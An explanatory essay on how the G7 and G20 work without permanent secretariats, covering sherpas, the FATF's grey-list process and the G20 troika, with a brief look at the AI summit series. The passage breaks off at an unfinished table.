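# How the G7 and G20 work without a secretariat, and whether the AI summits follow their model

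## What a secretariat does and how a forum can manage without one

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are forums in which the leaders and ministers of large economies meet to coordinate policy. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G20 adds China, India, Brazil and nine other countries and, since 2023, the African Union. Neither forum is based on a treaty, and neither has a secretariat, a permanent staff that serves an international body between its meetings. A different member takes the presidency each year, hosts the meetings and sets the agenda.

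The G20 has the workload of a large organization but employs nobody to book the rooms, write the drafts or keep track of what the last summit agreed. In *Concert Governance*, Hagebölling (2021) counted 114 face-to-face meetings under the German presidency of 2017, up from 65 under the Russian presidency of 2013 and roughly a dozen preparatory meetings a year just after the financial crisis of 2008. Thousands of officials took part in the 2017 meetings, many of them through 18 working groups and task forces. The agenda had also spread well beyond the crisis. Financial regulation, reform of the international financial institutions, macroeconomic policy and trade made up 88 percent of the leaders' commitments in 2008 and 23 percent in 2017.

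### Informal intergovernmental organizations

Political scientists call bodies of this kind informal intergovernmental organizations. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines one as a high-level association of three or more states that share explicit expectations without a formal treaty, and that meet repeatedly without a formal institutional arrangement such as a secretariat. "High-level" means that the participants (heads of government, ministers, ambassadors, central bank governors) can make political commitments for their states, which excludes networks of technical regulators. A communiqué or a press release is enough to make the expectations explicit. The paper also lists 235 borderline cases.

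Estimates of how common such bodies are depend on the definition used. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, report that their number has risen from 27 to over 140 since 1990, while the number of formal organizations rose only from 320 to 340. The figure of 140 probably includes some defunct bodies, since Vabulas and Snidal list 149 informal bodies created since 1815 and find that 130 still existed in some form in 2017. Roger and Rowan (2023) present a later dataset in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, in which informal bodies make up one-third of all international organizations now operating. They count a body as informal if states founded it with a non-binding instrument, even if it has a permanent staff. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, likewise groups the G20 with the Financial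 Stability Board, which has a small staff. The narrower definition, which excludes bodies with a permanent staff, is more useful for studying who does the secretarial work.

Vabulas and Snidal's earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), names four reasons for states to keep their cooperation informal: they surrender less autonomy, can change course more easily, control who learns what, and spend less on negotiation. The draft gives an example from August 2011, when markets were falling and the G20 states conferred by telephone. The South Korean government reported that they discussed the market falls and the instability that might follow. The states made no official announcement and published no agenda or minutes. A formal organization with procedures for convening its members would have struggled to do the same.

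Working informally has also become easier. Manulak and Snidal argue that secretariats made sense partly because communication between capitals used to be slow and expensive. In November 1866 a telegram of 780 words from the United States to France cost $19,540.50, three times the annual salary of the Secretary of State who sent it. At such prices it paid to gather diplomats and experts at a headquarters in one city to settle the details. Today a finance ministry can exchange drafts with nineteen others in an afternoon. The argument explains why informal bodies became feasible, but the G20's calendar suggests that technology doesn't replace meetings.

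By choosing an informal body, states mainly give up independence, meaning the body's ability to act with some autonomy from its members. Hagebölling, following the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, distinguishes this property of formal organizations from centralization, which is a stable structure with an administrative apparatus to run it. An informal body can build up centralization, as the G20 has with its working groups, but hardly independence. It therefore has no official who can raise a matter that every member would rather leave alone, as the United Nations Secretary-General can before the Security Council, and no neutral source of information about which members have kept their promises. Vabulas and Snidal add that without ratification at home an informal agreement misses a chance to win public support, and that governments can abandon it easily.

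Some of the savings from having no secretariat are also only transfers, because national governments pay their own staff to do the work instead. In 2017 Germany more than tripled the staff of its sherpa, the leader's personal representative who negotiates and prepares the summit, to well over a dozen civil servants.

These costs have led some informal bodies to hire permanent staff. Of the 149 bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset, 32 acquired a permanent secretariat, 11 of them together with a treaty. Full formalization took more than twenty years on average. But Hagebölling points out that the number of conversions stayed roughly constant between 1987 and 2017 while the number of informal bodies more than quadrupled, so each one became much less likely to convert. States seem to have found other ways to get a secretariat's work done.

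### The six secretarial functions

A secretariat has six functions: memory, drafting, logistics, analysis, monitoring of commitments, and contact with outsiders. The G20 has no secretariat and gets each of these from other sources. Most of the examples below come from Hagebölling.

Memory means keeping the records and knowing what members agreed and why. When Australia passed the G20 presidency to Turkey, it handed over its archives, talking points and advocacy plan. Drafting means producing the texts that members negotiate. The presidency prepares the drafts, and officials argue over them for months so that leaders deal only with the passages still in dispute. Logistics covers the calendar, the rooms and the circulation of papers. The G20 host sets up an online platform for the year, with a restricted section where officials find working group documents.

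Analysis means supplying the facts and expert judgement that a negotiation depends on. For instance, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives technical advice to the forum that the G20 set up on the world's excess steel capacity. Monitoring means checking whether governments did what they promised. The Financial Stability Board reviews whether its members follow the agreed financial standards, drawing heavily on surveillance by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

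Contact with outsiders covers business, trade unions, civil society and researchers. The G20 created a dialogue with business in 2010 and had added five more dialogues by 2015, including one for unions and one for think tanks. *Informal governance and transnational access in world politics*, which presents data on 94 informal bodies, finds that some are open to such groups and others closed.

A forum without its own secretariat can staff these functions in three common ways. An established organization can host the forum, a single member state can supply a technical secretariat, or the chair can rotate and each host can use its own civil servants. A forum can also switch between these arrangements. The Clean Energy Ministerial, an informal forum of energy ministers, began in 2010 with a secretariat inside the US Department of Energy and moved it to the International Energy Agency in Paris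 in 2016. The G20 has a rotating chair, and its previous, current and next presidencies work together as a "troika" to reduce disruption when the chair changes each year.

A rotating chair can perform some of the six functions more easily than others. Any capable government can organize meetings and write drafts for a year. Keeping institutional memory is harder, because each host must pass on its files and the next host must read them. Analysis requires experts and data that few governments could assemble for a single year in the chair. Monitoring is also difficult, because a presidency that grades its fellow members and itself can hardly claim to be neutral. A forum like the G20 is therefore likely to keep drafting and logistics in national hands and look elsewhere for analysis and monitoring.

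### Delegation and orchestration

A government can delegate a task to an international organization. In delegation, a principal authorizes an agent to act on its behalf, under a treaty or contract and on stated conditions, and can later withdraw that authority. The IMF also delegates internally. Its Board of Governors, on which every member country has a seat, delegates powers to an Executive Board, which selects and oversees the Managing Director.

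The G20 has no legal authority to delegate, so it can only ask the IMF and other organizations to act. Hagebölling and others call this orchestration, which means governing through other bodies by persuading and supporting them, without legal power over them. The G20 issues joint calls for action, convenes and coordinates the bodies concerned, publicly endorses their work, and gives them material help. A common form is the tasking, in which leaders or ministers ask an organization to do a specific piece of work and report back. Such links to other bodies are routine. The 2017 Hamburg summit declaration, for example, connected the G20's work to outside organizations in 31 places.

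An organization could in principle decline a G20 request, but it seldom has much reason to, because the governments making the request also sit on its governing bodies. At the IMF, voting power roughly follows the size of a country's financial stake, and the G20 countries together hold well over half of the votes. A Managing Director who ignored a G20 request would face the same finance ministries at the Fund's own board. Only that board can issue a binding instruction, under the Fund's own rules, but prior agreement in the G20 largely settles how the largest shareholders will vote. Countries outside the forum may experience such an agreement as a decision already taken, as Vabulas and Snidal observe of non-members of the G8 (the G7 when it included Russia).

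Hagebölling describes a tradeoff that limits how hard the members can push an organization. The more governments control it, the less competence they get from it. Close supervision does fairly little harm to expertise and administrative capacity, but it damages credibility and legitimacy. If the large shareholders dictated the findings of an IMF review, the review would lose most of its value as the independent check that the members wanted from the IMF. According to Hagebölling, governments therefore spread the work, taking technical help from bodies they control closely and credibility from bodies that are more independent of them and have a wider membership.

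The organizations also differ in how many G20 countries belong to them. Nearly all are members of the IMF, but several are not members of the OECD. That is one reason the OECD's role in the steel dispute, in which the United States and China are on opposite sides, has been contentious.

### The OECD, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board

The OECD, based in Paris, is an organization of mostly high-income democracies. It gained its 38th member in 2021, but China and India are not members. Members' contributions pay for a staff of more than 3,000, and governments also give voluntary funding for particular projects.

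The IMF is based in Washington and has a staff of about 3,000 and 191 member countries, including every country in the G20. Members' subscriptions supply most of the money it lends, and its income from loans and investments covers its running costs.

The Financial Stability Board, based in Basel, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 jurisdictions, including all the G20 countries, as well as the European Union and international bodies such as the IMF. Its secretariat has only a few dozen staff. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by the world's central banks, houses the secretariat and pays most of its costs.

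### The AI summits

Governments have also met in a series of summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, with more planned. Like the G20, the series changes hosts each time and has no underlying treaty, but it is less clear that it has members. Vabulas and Snidal place conference series one step below informal organizations on their scale of formality, because the participants are guests whom the host invites for the occasion, and they note that such a series typically borrows its secretariat. A conference series can grow into an informal organization if it acquires some structure of its own. How far the G20 can serve as a model for the AI summits depends on whether they have begun to acquire such structure, and on whose staff, if anyone's, they have been borrowing.

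## The G7: sherpas, a fixed rotation and a task force housed at the OECD

The G7 is older and much smaller than the G20, and its members' own officials have prepared its summits for fifty years. It also created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a permanent body on money laundering with its own secretariat at the OECD in Paris. The task force checks whether each country applies the rules it has accepted. The G7 has never created a comparable body for its work as a whole.

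### From private talks to national teams

The summits grew out of private meetings of finance ministers. From April 1973 the ministers of the United States, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom met periodically as the "Library Group" (Garavoglia and Bassi, *The Twenty G-7 Summits*, 1994). When Japan joined, they became the Group of Five. Two of the ministers, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France and Helmut Schmidt of West Germany, became their countries' leaders in 1974. The postwar exchange-rate system had collapsed and the first oil shock had followed, and both men wanted heads of government to discuss such problems the way the finance ministers had. Six leaders met at Rambouillet, near Paris, in November 1975, and Canada joined the following year.

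Leaders met for only two or three days, so each relied on a sherpa to settle the agenda and most of the text beforehand. The name comes from the guides who take climbers up the Himalayas. At first the sherpas were few and met sporadically. By 1994, according to Garavoglia and Bassi, they held regular sessions with whole national teams, which included deputies called sous-sherpas, the political directors of the foreign ministries and other senior officials. The book describes a "creeping institutionalization" and notes that these officials were much less close to the leaders than the first sherpas had been.

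The teams grew because the agenda expanded. The communiqués of the first five summits dealt almost entirely with economics. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the leaders issued a political declaration at Venice in 1980, and foreign policy stayed on the agenda from then on. The trade ministers of the United States, Japan and Canada began meeting regularly with the European trade commissioner in 1982, and the finance ministers of all seven members began regular meetings in 1986. Etienne (2024), a former French sherpa, likewise describes an informal meeting of a few leaders that soon expanded to cover foreign and security policy.

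In January 1979 the four largest Western powers tried to return to the original format. Giscard d'Estaing invited the American, British and West German leaders to Guadeloupe, without ministers, a large staff or a final declaration. The participants thought the meeting a success. The countries left out protested and pushed to bring security into the regular summits to prevent another such meeting. Some of the G7's bureaucracy thus exists because members preferred lengthy preparation to being excluded.

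### A sherpa's year

Peter Boehm was Canada's sherpa for six summits, including the 2018 summit that Canada hosted in Charlevoix, Quebec. In *De l'utilité du G7*, Boehm (2019) explains that the host country's leader begins the year by proposing the themes, new initiatives and ministerial meetings. On the sherpa's advice, the leader also decides which initiatives from earlier summits to revisit. For 2018, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau chose gender equality as the main theme, alongside inclusive growth, the future of work, the defence of democracy against foreign threats, and the oceans.

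The sherpas then meet at intervals through the winter and spring, and their deputies meet in between. *G7/G8 Sherpas Meetings*, from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, gives dates for 2004, when the United States was host. The foreign-affairs deputies met in mid-February, the sherpas in mid-March and the deputies again at the end of March. In April both groups met, a week apart. The deputies met again in May at Sea Island, Georgia, the site of the June summit, and the sherpas met in Washington in October. The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview* adds that sherpas also have deputies for finance, and that political directors handle international crises.

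The working groups sit below them. Boehm counted 34 negotiating groups under the French presidency of 2019, slightly more than Canada had run the year before, on subjects including foreign investment, sanctions against North Korea, food security, and crime and terrorism. Ministers also meet and issue their own statements. In 2018 Canada held most of its ministerial meetings before the summit and paired them. Finance and development ministers, for example, met in the same place a week before the leaders and shared one session. Environment, energy and fisheries ministers met in September to continue the summit's work on oceans.

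Drafting requires considerable tactical judgement. The United States had rejected the Paris climate agreement in 2017, and Canada wanted a text that all seven could sign. It therefore focused its proposals on ocean health and the resilience of coastal communities, because unusually strong hurricanes had hit the United States. It also had seven separate agreements negotiated in advance, so that the subjects it cared about would survive if the main communiqué failed. The sherpas discussed whether to attempt a communiqué, since one with very little content might be worse than none. They decided to try, and the Canadians kept in reserve a summary that the chair could issue on its own authority.

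The sherpas were still negotiating during the night as the summit opened. One of the last disputes was over the phrase "the rules-based international order". In *The Room Where it Happens*, a 2021 interview with Van Dusen, Boehm said he argued the point with John Bolton, the US national security adviser, in front of the leaders. The leaders settled it in an improvised discussion, and the communiqué recorded an agreed disagreement on climate. After it was published, President Donald Trump withdrew his support on Twitter. A secretariat could not have prevented that, because consensus among seven governments requires all seven to stand by the result. Boehm says the main drawback of the method is that a single uncooperative member can veto a decision.

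Hosts have since risked less on the last night of a summit. Ahead of the summit at Evian in France, Boehm told Van Dusen (2026), in *Policy Q&A*, that the G7 has "all but abandoned" the consensual communiqué in favour of short declarations on single subjects. He also thinks the ministers' meetings give a more accurate picture of the group than the leaders' summit does, and calls the finance ministers' track almost untouchable. The United States took part in all the preparatory meetings for Evian, despite its president's dislike of multilateral work.

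The handover traditionally takes one sentence at the end of the communiqué, in which the leaders thank the host and look forward to meeting in the next country. The sherpas still have to follow up on what the leaders promised. According to a US government description reproduced in SurfDoc's *Sous-Sherpa*, this is part of the foreign-affairs deputy's job, both inside the government and with the other members. The next host may also adopt a predecessor's project, as President Emmanuel Macron did when he kept the advisory council on gender equality that Canada had created and made it central to France's 2019 presidency.

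### Why a fixed order of hosts replaces a troika

The order of hosts has hardly changed since the start. France hosted in 1975, followed by the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, and the rotation returned to France in 1982. At the 1989 Paris summit, the leaders spoke of opening a new round, the third.

Canada's hosting dates show the regular rotation and its one long disruption, which came from Russia's membership. Canada hosted every seven years, in 1981, 1988, 1995 and 2002. Its next turns came after eight years, in 2010 and 2018, because Russia had joined the group and hosted in 2006. Russia was due to host again in 2014, at Sochi, and Boehm attended the only preparatory meeting, in Moscow that February. After Russia's intervention in Crimea, the other members met in The Hague in March, about three months before the summit, and moved it to Brussels,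 keeping the dates already set for Sochi. With Russia gone, Canada hosted again after seven years, in 2025.

A government that knows years ahead when it will host can plan for it without a formal arrangement. The G7's small size helps even more. Every sherpa attends every sherpa meeting, so last year's host and next year's host are always present, and a troika would add a second meeting of the same people. The G20 has about three times as many members, so successive hosts can't count on working so closely together.

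Individuals also keep some of the memory. Boehm draws on thirty years of summits, and Macron was a sherpa before he became president. When the British prepared their 2021 summit, they asked the Canadians how they had staged theirs, handled the negotiations and consulted civil society. Nobody had appointed the Canadians as advisers. The British went to them because they had recent experience, having held the presidency three years earlier. France had hosted more recently, in 2019, but no leaders' communiqué had appeared since Canada's summit in Charlevoix, and the American presidency of 2020 had ended without a summit.

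### Gaps in the record

This kind of memory works while the right people are still in office and willing to help, but it is weaker as a record that anyone else can consult. The G7 Research Group, an academic team, maintains the public list of sherpa meetings, marks it "incomplete" and notes that governments released no documents. For the 1994 Naples summit, an Italian publisher and a research institute printed all the earlier declarations in one volume, partly to give the participants an up-to-date source of information. Governments had their own files, but a forum with a staff would normally keep such a collection itself.

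The loss matters most for old promises, because each host chooses which earlier initiatives to revive, and a commitment can be forgotten without anyone deciding to abandon it. The leaders tried to correct this in one field, development, by setting up a working group of officials in 2009 to report on their commitments. Its first full report came out for the 2010 Muskoka summit in Canada. More have followed, including a comprehensive one roughly every three years.

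These reports record what the G7 promised to poorer countries, but the members write them about themselves. For aid figures they can draw on an outside source, because the OECD records what donors spend. According to *What is the G7 and how does it operate?*, by the German development ministry BMZ, OECD figures show that the seven provide about 75 percent of the world's official development assistance. No comparable statistics exist for many of the other promises in a G7 communiqué.

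### The Financial Action Task Force

In July 1989 the G7 leaders agreed to convene a task force on a single problem, money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money. Paragraph 53 of their Paris declaration, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Paris Economic Summit* (1989), lists eight measures against illegal drugs. The last is to convene a "financial action task force" of summit countries and other interested countries. The task force was to assess existing cooperation against the use of banks for money laundering and to consider further preventive steps, including changes to national law. France would call the first meeting, and the task force would report by April 1990.

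The declaration gave the task force no staff, no lasting mandate and no power over anyone. The task force attracted less attention than the environment, which took up ten of the communiqué's 22 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*. It first met on 18 September 1989, according to *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations* (Zagaris, 1989). The following spring it delivered forty recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and have banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

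The members kept the task force going to find out who followed its recommendations. They added the financing of terrorism to its work after the attacks of September 2001, and later the financing of weapons proliferation. They renewed its mandate for fixed terms until 2019, when their ministers made it open-ended. The task force began with sixteen members, including the seven summit countries and the European Commission, and Indonesia became the fortieth in 2023. The members suspended Russia that same year and had taken no further action against it by February 2026, as the Ukrainian financial site Мінфін reported in *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026).

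### From recommendations to a public list

The checking starts with a mutual evaluation. Experts from other governments, supported by secretariat staff, examine whether a country's laws meet the recommendations and whether they have any effect in practice, since a country can pass the required laws and still convict no one. A new round of evaluations opened with reports on Belgium and Malaysia, which the task force's members adopted in October 2025. FATF (2025) described the new assessments as more time-bound and more concerned with results.

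A country that does badly in a review gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of reviewers drafts an action plan in consultation with its government, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (FIA, 2025). The government commits at a high political level to carrying out the plan by set dates, and the task force then puts the country on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The country reports regularly to the regional group. Once it has completed all or nearly all of the plan, reviewers visit to check whether the reforms are real and likely to last. The plenary of all members then decides by consensus whether to take the country off the list.

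Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole procedure in two years, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The task force listed it on 25 October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions. Its government strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information about who owns companies, and increased investigations and prosecutions. On 19 June 2026 the plenary found the plan substantially complete, which cleared the way for a visit. On 30 October it removed the country from the list, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco.

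The plenary keeps a second list, the "black list", for countries with the most serious failings: North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The task force calls on governments to end their banks' correspondent relationships with North Korean banks and to close any branches those North Korean banks have abroad, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor. For Myanmar it asks only for closer checks on customers and transactions, in proportion to the risk.

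By October 2024 the task force had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112 of them, and 85 of those had since made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. The FATF's *grey list* (2026) of 19 June had 22 names, and the four removals in October left 18.

The lists have no legal force of their own. American banks' obligations, for example, come from US statutes and regulations, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). A grey listing does not require special checks on every customer with a link to the country. But foreign banks may examine payments from a listed country more closely, which adds delay and expense. A government can therefore ignore the task force's advice more easily than the banks' response to the list.

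This kind of pressure works on countries that want access to international banking and have a government able to pass and enforce the laws. It has worked badly on Iran, which the task force says has left most of its action plan undone since 2016. The figure of 85 measures completed reforms and doesn't directly show how much dirty money still moves. In October 2026 the task force's president, Giles Thomson, put the worldwide cost of fraud at around 500 billion dollars a year and said he feared the worst was still to come, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

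### Hosted by the OECD, run by its own members

The FATF's secretariat has its offices at the OECD's headquarters, and the OECD supplies administrative services, but the FATF is not an OECD programme. Its members pay for the secretariat, choose the president and set the work programme, and the OECD's governing council does not approve the FATF's recommendations or lists.

The task force's separation from the OECD is clearest in its membership. Some of its members do not belong to the OECD, including Malaysia, one of the first two countries evaluated in the new round. In June 2026 the plenary approved an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as the next vice-president (US Treasury, 2026), and India is not an OECD member either. Thomson, who is British, took over the presidency from Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico in July 2026 and will serve until June 2028 (FATF, 2026). The president's two-year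 term is twice as long as a G7 host's, and the staff stay when the president leaves.

The task force also takes political instructions from its own members. In October 2026 the plenary agreed to speed up the application of its rules to cryptocurrencies and other virtual assets. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) describes this as a response to an April declaration by FATF ministers.

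The 1989 declaration also shows the other way to use the OECD, which is to assign it a task. In paragraph 37 the leaders asked the OECD to examine how to develop environmental indicators, as part of work it already had under way. The OECD's staff and committees would do the work, its member governments would oversee it, and the result would be an OECD product. For money laundering, the leaders convened a new group of governments, and the OECD gave it a place to work in Paris. The two arrangements differ in who can change the project's direction and who has to answer for the result.

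Because the OECD housed it, the small task force could start checking countries without first needing its own headquarters treaty, personnel system or building. Its members could also enlarge its mandate and membership without asking the OECD's members to change the OECD's. But the arrangement causes some confusion about who is responsible. A government unhappy with its place on the grey list has to raise the matter with the task force's plenary, not the OECD.

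### Can seven states set the rules for two hundred?

The seven founding governments and a few others wrote the first recommendations, which almost every country now has to satisfy. In a 2010 interview quoted by Hagebölling, Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, called the G20 "a self-appointed group" with an arbitrary composition and said the G7 and G8 represented only the richest countries. The complaint applies more strongly to the task force, because it tells foreign banks which countries to distrust, which the G20 rarely does in its communiqués.

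Thomson reported that evaluations in the least developed countries rated 84 percent of the assessed outcomes as low in effectiveness. Poor countries may really have weak defences against money laundering, but the ratings also suggest that the rules were designed for governments with many more trained supervisors, investigators and prosecutors.

The task force reaches non-members partly through regional bodies. Countries outside the FATF belong to one of nine, which apply the same recommendations, evaluate their own members and help them to reform. Côte d'Ivoire works with the West African body GIABA, and Bulgaria and Monaco with MONEYVAL in Europe. The task force and the regional bodies form what FATF (2026) calls a Global Network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers. A Guest Initiative also brings some non-members into the task force's own meetings. The IMF and the World Bank, to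 which nearly every country belongs, use the recommendations in their own assessments, which gives the recommendations a legitimacy that the seven G7 governments could not have given them.

The task force also evaluates its founders. In 2026 the plenary adopted evaluations of three G7 countries: Italy in February, Canada in June and the United States in October. Members can be listed too. South Africa, which belongs to both the task force and the G20, was on the grey list until October 2025, though no G7 country has been on it.

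The rules for listing have changed in response to the complaint. In October 2024 FATF (2024) announced new criteria meant to ease pressure on the least developed countries and focus on those that pose greater risks to the international financial system. Two years later the plenary agreed on tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, so they can start with the reforms that matter most.

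This answers much of the objection. More countries now evaluate, attend and advise than in 1989, and the poorest have won some relief. But countries that belong only to a regional body have gained more of a role in applying the rules than in making them, and they have no vote of their own in the plenary, which still makes the final decision on a listing.

### The G7 and its task force on the six functions

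The table shows how the G7 and the FATF score on the six secretarial functions. The scores are relative and reflect how reliably somebody does the work, not the merits of the policy.

| Function | G7 | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Weak: national files, experienced sherpas, and public records kept largely by outsiders | Strong: permanent staff, published evaluations and a running file on each listed country |
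| Drafting | Strong: the host writes, and sherpas and deputies negotiate | Strong: staff and working groups prepare texts for the plenary |
| Logistics | Strong: the host organizes the year, at its own expense | Strong: the secretariat has a permanent base at the OECD |
| Analysis | Mixed: ministries supply some, and the OECD and IMF much of the rest | Strong within its field: members pool cases and data |
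| Monitoring | Weak: members report on themselves, mainly on development | Strong: other governments evaluate, and the plenary publishes the results |
| Contact with outsiders | Mixed: regular, but dependent on each host | Mixed: close to banks, more distant from others affected |

The G7 and the task force differ most in institutional memory and monitoring, and the task force's permanent staff explains only part of the difference. The task force covers a single field, in which experts can specify what a government should do and then check whether it has done it. Many G7 promises are too vague to check this way. A secretariat for the whole G7 could keep better records, but it would struggle to evaluate a pledge to defend the rules-based international order.

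The G7 depends heavily on others for analysis. Boehm singles out the OECD's studies of economic trends, future jobs, oceans and climate change as valuable to recent summits. The task force can draw on evidence its members already hold. Its October 2026 report on scam compounds, where criminals often force captive workers to defraud people online, uses more than 100 case studies. Thomson cited figures from Thailand, where stolen money could leave the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims took an average of 20 hours to realize they had lost it.

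Neither body has a settled way of hearing outsiders. In 2018 Canada supported seven "engagement groups", for business, labour, women, young people, scientists, think tanks and civil society, and brought members of its gender equality council into the summit, but the next host could have dropped all of this. The task force deals more regularly with banks, which apply its standards every day, and in June 2026 it adopted reports urging governments to share more information with the private sector. Charities and migrant workers have less say, though overcautious banks can block their transfers. The task force now tells governments that closer checks should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate non-profit work or the money migrants send home.

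## The G20 troika and the refusal of a permanent staff

A country that chairs the G20 may not chair it again for nearly twenty years, and by then few of the officials who ran its last presidency will still be in their jobs. The G20 is too large to pass work from one host to the next as casually as the G7 does, so it relies on the troika. Several governments thought the troika wasn't enough and wanted a permanent secretariat, but others refused.

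### From the finance ministers to the leaders

The G20 began in 1999 as a forum of finance ministers and central bank governors. According to Hagebölling, one early option was to tie it to the IMF and the World Bank and have the chairs of two of their ministerial committees preside jointly. That might have let the forum use the two institutions' large permanent staffs. The founders chose a national chair instead, and in 2002 the finance ministers introduced the troika.

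Heads of government took over the format in November 2008 to deal with the financial crisis. They met in Washington, London, Pittsburgh, Toronto and Seoul within two years, which left some hosts only a few months to prepare. Governments lent each other people to help. In 2009 Shriti Vadera gave up her post as a British minister to act as a link between the outgoing and incoming chairs. Britain also lent a senior official to Canada, the host of the 2010 Toronto summit.

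A borrowed official knows things that aren't in the files, such as which sentence in a communiqué took three nights to negotiate and which government nearly rejected it. But these loans happened only when one government was willing to give up a capable person and another was willing to let a foreign official see its preparations. They were personal arrangements, and the next host had no obligation to repeat them.

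### The case for a secretariat, and the case against

South Korea reportedly called for a "cyber" secretariat when it took over the presidency for 2010, but the leaders paid the idea little attention at their summit. France, which was due to take the chair that November, made a more prominent proposal. President Nicolas Sarkozy called for a secretariat on 25 August at the annual conference of French ambassadors (Présidence de la République, *Speech by the President of the Republic*, 2010). It would oversee the implementation of the G20's important decisions, according to *Sarkozy proposes G20 secretariat*, a report by the German news agency DPA. Sarkozy also wanted the group to do more work on development and climate change.

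The Korean government supported Sarkozy. The Korea Times (2010) reported that Sakong Il, who chaired the committee preparing the Seoul summit, welcomed the French proposal at a symposium in September and said formal discussions would start in November. The newspaper linked his remarks to emerging economies' wish for better representation in world decision-making. It credited Sarkozy with raising the idea first, but according to Hagebölling, Korea had already suggested its own version.

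Brazil, Canada and China were also sympathetic, while Japan, Italy and the United States opposed a secretariat. The disagreement therefore split the G7 rather than dividing rich economies from emerging ones. Opponents mainly worried that the G20 would lose the flexibility and informality that had let leaders act quickly in 2008. Supporters also had to consider that some members might lose interest in a G20 with a secretariat, and that better follow-up of decisions would be of little use if the largest economies stopped making decisions there.

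The scholars Hagebölling reviews disagreed along similar lines. Supporters of a secretariat said the G20 needed a permanent office to manage its growing agenda and its relations with outsiders. Some thought a more formal G20 would also be easier to hold to account. Opponents replied that a secretariat could develop its own aims. They also said that, even if it made the G20 better run, it might reduce the forum's legitimacy by making it look like a world government competing with the more inclusive United Nations.

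The two camps had different kinds of secretariat in mind. An office that keeps files and reminds governments of deadlines poses little threat to their control, but one that publicly reports which governments have broken their promises, or proposes subjects for the agenda, has some influence of its own. Sarkozy's plan for a secretariat to oversee implementation could have meant either kind. Subacchi and Pickford wrote in a paper for the London institute Chatham House that a permanent secretariat could help make the G20 more representative but would take time to build.

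### The British compromise

Sarkozy asked the British prime minister, David Cameron, to report on global governance for the Cannes summit of November 2011. British officials wrote the report after consulting people and organizations abroad. In *Governance for growth*, Cameron (2011) rejected turning the G20 into a formal layer of government above the IMF and the World Bank. He argued that leaders had turned to an informal group in 2008 because they could explore an agreement there without being constrained by binding rules and then carry it out through existing institutions, rather than because they lacked formal institutions.

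Cameron also opposed a permanent secretariat with a role in policy, because it would take control of the G20 away from its members. But he accepted that an informal group could still be better organized, and recommended formalizing the troika and giving it a small secretariat. This office would be part of the presidency and work under its chairmanship, and officials seconded from G20 countries could staff it. They would track progress on the work each host inherited and stay in contact with non-members. The office would presumably have moved to a new capital each December.

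The report also listed working practices. The troika would meet at least four times in each presidency: early on, after the first quarter, around the middle of the year, and soon after the summit. The G20 would create a permanent working group only if every member agreed. A host could set up a task force, but it would disband when the host's presidency ended. The members would review the remaining groups regularly or give them an expiry date.

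These rules addressed a weakness in the rotating chair. A host gains some credit for launching a new group but little for closing one that another government started, so without a rule the number of groups will tend to grow. Cameron's secretariat could have kept the list, but the members would still have decided whether to close a group.

Cameron was less reluctant about permanent bodies with a technical job than about one to coordinate the leaders. In the same report, he urged the G20 to make the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, a legal entity and put it on a more enduring and independent footing.

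### What the leaders adopted at Cannes

The leaders took up only part of this. In the G20 (2011) declaration, they welcomed Cameron's report and stated that the G20 "is a Leader-led and informal group and it should remain so". They also formalized the troika, to "steer the work of the G20 in consultation with its members", and told their sherpas to develop working practices under the incoming Mexican presidency. The shorter G20 communiqué from the same summit repeats the decisions on informality and the troika.

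The declaration's section on governance does not mention a secretariat. The leaders kept the troika from Cameron's recommendation but dropped the staff that was to support it. They also gave the troika no budget, no schedule of meetings and no procedure for resolving disagreements among its three members. Without these, the troika has less power than the word "steer" suggests. Since it acts in consultation with the other members, it cannot impose priorities on them or on the country in the chair.

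The Nicolas Berggruen Institute, a think tank whose members included the former leaders Gordon Brown, Paul Martin and Gerhard Schröder, still sought a middle way and wrote to President Felipe Calderón of Mexico. GlobalCapital reported that the institute rejected a secretariat as a "bureaucratic edifice" and proposed a permanent team of sherpas, seconded from every G20 member, to work with the troika before each summit. The team would have been close to a secretariat, except that each official would still have answered to a national leader.

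Mexico's presidency strengthened the sherpas in a more modest way. From the 2012 Los Cabos summit onward, they met in person about every two months and became, in effect, the G20's steering group. In 2014 Australia tried to reduce the need for administration by cutting back the agenda. According to Hagebölling, this did little to slow the G20's growth.

### Three years for every host

A G20 presidency starts on 1 December and lasts a year, but the host's work in the troika lasts three. In its first year, a country sits in as the next host and learns what it will inherit. It chairs in the second and advises its successor in the third. The hosts of 2024 to 2027 show how the memberships overlap:

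| Presidency | Previous host | Current host | Next host |
|---|---|---|---|
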